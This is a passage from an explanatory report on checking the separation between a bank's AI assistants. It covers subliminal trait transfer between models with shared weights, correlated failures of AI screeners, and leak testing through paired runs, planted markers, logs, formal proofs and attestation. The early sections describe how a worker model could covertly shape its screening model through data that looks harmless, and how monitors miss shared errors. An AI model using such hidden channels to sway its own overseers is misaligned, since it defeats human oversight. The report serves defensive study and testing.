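Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why a shared start matters. In a simplified version, the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. The matrix J describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the student's training inputs, so the teacher's outputs on those inputs change by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the step size. Comparing the two movements gives

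Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher. If the training inputs reveal any part of the teacher's change, the student moves at least partly in the same direction, even if those inputs have nothing to do with the trait. The weights that produce the numbers also help produce the preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, training on the same numbers may produce quite different changes.

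*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the proof as a result about what happens near the shared starting point. The proof covers one small training step, whereas real training takes many and can move both models far from that point. The proof also does not establish how strong the transfer will be, or rule out transfer between models with different starting points.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect persists over many training steps. The researchers trained a small teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognise 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. At most steps, the training also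 pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of each step, the student matched the three outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

These experiments show that removing visible signs of a trait from the training data may not stop another model from acquiring it. If the bank trains a screener on its deal assistant's messages, and both start from the same base model, the assistant may influence the screener even if every message looks harmless. The experiments tested preferences, letter counting and digit recognition, so they do not establish that a screener would acquire a worker's blind spots.

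### Making a second check more useful

A correlated check can still be worth having. With a correlation of 0.5, the second filter in the earlier example catches almost half of the harmful messages that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar benefit with 15 open models. For each model, they used a simple classifier that judged from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true or false. When they compared two models, the less accurate classifier exposed, on average, about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

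The benefit depends on how the bank combines the checks. If either filter can block a message, the pair never misses more harmful messages than the better filter would alone, although it may block more harmless ones. A majority vote can be less accurate than its best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

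Two different models fail much more independently than two copies of the same model. Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. For two filters that each miss 5% of cases, the lower correlation would reduce the share missed by both from about 4.1% to 2.2%.

Choosing a different developer as well adds less. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models misjudged fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors were not distinguishably more correlated between small models from the same family than between those from different families.

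A screener's accuracy can therefore matter more than its origin. Suppose the bank replaces a screener that misses 5% with one from another developer that misses 10%, and the correlation with the first filter falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The joint miss rate rises from 2.6% to 3.1%, using the formula for unequal miss rates, p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Giving the second check different inputs removes one shared cause of failure. If the worker and the screener both read a supplier's email, the same misleading sentence can affect both. A screener that receives only the proposed payment and the company's own records does not see that sentence. The studies of correlated errors gave every model the same questions, so they do not measure how much this helps. However, a screener without the email cannot check whether the supplier asked for the payment.

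A rule enforced by ordinary software, such as one that rejects account numbers missing from the company's records, differs more from the worker than another model does. The rule can still fail when a record is wrong, but that failure has little to do with what misleads a model.

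## How can a firm or a regulator check that a separation holds?

A firm can list everything the two sides share, change a secret on one side and look for effects on the other, search for planted data, and review access records. These checks can find leaks but cannot prove there are none. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of leak through a small piece of software, such as the bank's gateway, if the proof's assumptions hold. No test or proof shows that the bank has chosen the right policy.

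### List what both sides share

The bank with two assistants should start with the list, because it determines what the later tests have to cover. The list should include people as well as machines.

| Shared item | What could cross | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Deal files | Does each assistant have its own login? |
| Calendar | Deal names in meeting titles | Does anything check entries before the trading side reads them? |
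| Memory and logs | Text from earlier conversations | Which accounts can search them? |
| Model provider | Whether someone has recently sent a particular text | Do the two desks have separate caches? |
| Model weights | Facts learned from deal files | Has the bank trained the model on either desk's data? |
| Risk department | Hints, through changed trading limits | Do the people who set limits know about deals? |
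| Senior manager | Deal secrets, and influence over trades | Does the manager need the deal files? |
| Administrators | Permission to open anything | Can they read a file without leaving a record? |

The FDA's questions about dependencies could help with the list, but PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard for firms that handle card data, has a stricter test. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "adequate network segmentation" in the PCI DSS?*, a firm may treat a system as outside the standard's scope only if an attacker who had taken over the system still could not affect the security of the card data. The bank could likewise imagine an attacker in full control of the trading assistant and ask which items on the list that attacker could use.

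Staff will forget some items, especially old services that nobody thinks of as connections. The bank can compare the list with its network and login records and add any service that both sides have contacted.

### Change the secret and compare

The bank can test for noninterference by comparing runs that differ only in the secret, using a test copy of its systems. Acme is about to receive a takeover offer in one version but not in the other, and everything the traders are allowed to see is identical. The testers put the same questions to the trading assistant in both versions and compare its answers, its refusals, its response times, the files it opens and the trading limits that apply.

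The firm or regulator should change the secret at its source and let the rest of the system react. If they only swap one document in the deal folder, the deal assistant will not add a meeting to the calendar and the risk department will not cut a limit, so the test will miss both of these routes by which the secret could leak. The bank cannot repeat a senior manager's decisions with a different secret, so for people it has to rely on interviews, records and the kind of trading analysis that Haselmann and colleagues carried out.

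*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a similar method for tracing which inputs influence a model's actions. Researchers would remove or alter an input and measure how the odds of each action change. The paper lists this as a direction for future research.

One pair of runs proves little because a language model's answers can vary even when nothing else changes. Suppose the assistant refuses 6 of 200 questions when there is no deal and 20 of 200 when there is one. If the deal made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time, so the bank should look for a leak. Smaller effects take far more questions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 3% to 4%, the bank would need about 5,300 questions in each version.

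Comparing many measures also produces false alarms. If the testers compare 20 measures and investigate any difference that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, they should expect about one false alarm even when nothing leaks. They can repeat the test with new questions to see whether the difference persists.

### Plant a marker and search for it

A marker is invented data that should not appear anywhere else. The bank could create a file on a fictional takeover with a random eight-letter project name and let the deal assistant work on it for a week. Testers would then ask the trading assistant about the companies involved and search everything on the trading side for the name, including final answers, stored memories, logs and messages between agents. There are about 209 billion eight-letter names (26⁸), so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

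Putting a different marker in each place helps locate a leak. If the name in the calendar turns up and the one in the deal file does not, the bank knows to check the calendar first.

An assistant may also reveal the deal without using its name, for instance by mentioning "a possible bid at about forty euros a share". The search therefore has to detect paraphrases, as *AgentLeak*'s did, and it will miss some. The bank can estimate what share it misses by placing 100 paraphrased leaks in the trading side's records and counting how many the search fails to find.

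Marker searches and paired tests find different leaks. A refusal to discuss Acme contains no marker, so only the paired test would detect it. But markers can stay in the live system for months and may reveal a leak through a route that the test copy lacks.

### Compare the access records

Access records help the bank check a separation only if each assistant and each employee has a separate login. The SEC alleged that users of Virtu's trade database did not each have one.

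A firm or regulator can test complete mediation directly by comparing the gateway's log with the file store's own log, which should show the same requests. If the file store delivered a document that does not appear in the gateway's log, either someone has bypassed the gateway or the log is incomplete.

The bank can also compare the files each person or assistant opened with the files their work required. The trading assistant opening a deal file would be an obvious breach, but if an administrator opened 40 deal files during a routine backup, a reviewer has to ask why. The reviewer needs to be independent of the administrators, who should not be able to edit the log.

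Records show who opened a document but not what they did with its contents. Where possible, the bank should log each document's name instead of its text, so that the log does not become another copy of the secrets.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the bank tests its assistant n times and finds no leak. If each use leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

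(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Even after 1,000 trials without a leak, the assistant could still leak in about 0.3% of uses, or 3,000 times in a million. To show that it leaks less than once in a million uses, the bank would need about 3 million trials without a leak.

That calculation assumes that the testers notice every leak. If they notice only 80% of leaks, the limit after 1,000 clean trials rises to 3,750 in a million.

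It also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 10 questions with 100 small variations each, and either all variations of a question leak or none do. The bank then has only 10 independent trials, and the leak rate could be as high as 26%.

The bound does not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. One question in a billion might make the assistant reveal a takeover target. A test of a thousand ordinary questions would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The bank should pay skilled people to attack the system, but if they fail, it learns only that those people did not succeed in the time they had.

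These results, including the 1,000 clean trials, apply only to the version of the assistant that the bank tested, and not to later versions if the provider updates the model.

### A proof about the gateway

In formal verification, engineers write a property, such as "the gateway never returns a deal file to the trading assistant", in mathematical language. They then prove that the program has this property for every possible request, rather than testing a sample of requests. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

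The best-known example for separation is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that all the programs running on the kernel were hostile and worked together, and that the attacker knew the whole system's code and configuration. The proof covers every sequence of requests these programs could make, including those no tester would think of.

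The proof does not cover precise timing. For example, a program could make a request to the kernel just before its turn on the processor ended, which would delay the next program's turn. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, so designers should reduce how much information these channels can carry. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the start-up code work correctly, and that attached devices cannot write directly to memory.

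Even so, the seL4 project reports no failures of the kernel's verified code to match its specification since 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code and assumption, including the start-up code and assumptions about hardware. The bank should therefore focus its tests on whatever a proof does not cover.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most firms. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that designing, coding and verifying it took about 25 person-years, including about 20 for the proof. AI has greatly reduced the cost of some proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic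 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The two projects proved different things, so their costs are not directly comparable. The seL4 proofs describe everything the verified kernel code does. Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. These proofs rely on models of the processor and Linux, and they do not rule out other bugs. A gateway with this guarantee would not return stray memory contents in response to a malformed request, but it might still send a trader the wrong file.

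In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification common, partly because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof that a model writes. Stating the right property would then be harder than proving it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that verification has become mainstream but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". Keles argues that engineers should specify which properties of which program they have proved, because people still have to check the definitions and the model of the machine.

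If the bank proved that the gateway refuses the trading assistant every file labelled as a deal, the proof would still depend on correct labels, as with Bell and LaPadula's rules. It also would not show that the calendar used the gateway at all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that fixed rules have one practical advantage, because narrowing the permitted actions cannot allow anything the old rules excluded. A language model used as a filter gives no such assurance, since retraining it to catch one kind of leak may make it miss another.

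### Which code is running?

A proof about one version of the gateway is no help if the bank runs another. Hardware attestation lets a regulator check which version the machine loaded. When the machine starts, a protected part of its hardware computes a fingerprint of the code the machine loads. The hardware then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that the machine's software cannot read. The regulator can send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the report, so that the bank cannot reuse an old report. If the fingerprint matches the version that experts verified, the regulator knows that the machine loaded that version.

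The fingerprint can also include the policy file, so an unauthorised change to the rules would show up. But attestation does not show whether the policy is good or whether every request passes through the attested machine. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the correct code after it has started.

### How the card industry tests isolation

The payment card standard PCI DSS, for example, requires evidence of isolation. A shop that separates its card systems from the rest of its network can save money by leaving the other systems out of its assessment, but it must test the separation. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, testers must try to break through the separation at least once every 12 months and after any change to it. The tests must cover every separation control in use and confirm that the controls isolate the card systems from all systems outside the assessment.

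Companies that provide services to other firms must run penetration tests on their segmentation controls at least every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025). The tester may be an employee but must be independent within the organisation, and the company must keep the results for its assessors.

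Firms can still treat such testing as a paperwork exercise. *Penetration Testing of Segmentation Controls for PCI DSS* (Odian, 2020) describes a test report that a company submitted as evidence. According to the report, whether the barriers needed testing depended on the company's own risk assessment, although the standard required tests wherever a firm relied on such barriers.

The bank could copy the timetable, the independence rule and the duty to retest after changes, but it would need other tests too, because a network test mainly checks which machines can connect to which. The deal assistant and the trading assistant may both have permission to use the calendar, so a tester who looked only for forbidden connections would find nothing wrong. The bank would also have to retest often, since it may change its models, tools and prompts many times in six months. It can reduce this work by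 keeping the model outside the enforcement layer, so that a new model does not invalidate a proof about the gateway. It would still have to redo the paired tests and marker searches.

### Prescribe the design or the result?

A regulator could require the bank to give its assistants separate servers, logins and memory, or it could require that no deal secret reach the trading side and ask the bank for evidence. PCI DSS offers a similar choice. Under its "defined approach", a firm follows the stated requirement and the assessor uses the standard's own test procedures. Under the "customized approach", the firm must meet the requirement's stated objective but may choose how.

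The customized approach takes more work. For each requirement a firm meets this way, it must analyse the risk at least once a year and get senior management to approve the documents, according to WithPCI. The assessor then has to devise tests for that firm's controls as well as run them. In *PCI DSS 4.0*, GuidePoint Security expects this to significantly affect the cost of assessments. Firms that assess themselves cannot use the customized approach, according to the assessment firm Schellman.

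| | Rule that prescribes an architecture | Rule that prescribes an outcome plus evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | May force it to rebuild systems that are already safe | Leaves the design open, but requires analysis and repeated tests |
| Ease of inspection | An inspector can work from a checklist | An inspector has to understand the design and judge the tests |
| Risk of paper compliance | Separate servers that still share an administrator or a calendar | Easy tests, or a narrow definition of a leak |
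| New technology | The rule may not mention the component that leaks | The rule still applies, but the firm may need new tests |

A prescribed architecture suits small firms and common products, because neither the firm nor the inspector has to invent a test. A large bank with unusual systems and staff who can test them is better suited to a rule that specifies only the outcome. The regulator should still require individual logins, access records and a list of shared components, because the bank could not produce convincing evidence without them.

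It is harder to stop a bank from setting itself easy tests, because it knows its own weak points and can avoid them. A regulator could choose the secrets and the questions itself and reveal them only on the day of the test. It could also plant a few leaks beforehand to see whether the bank's own checks find them.
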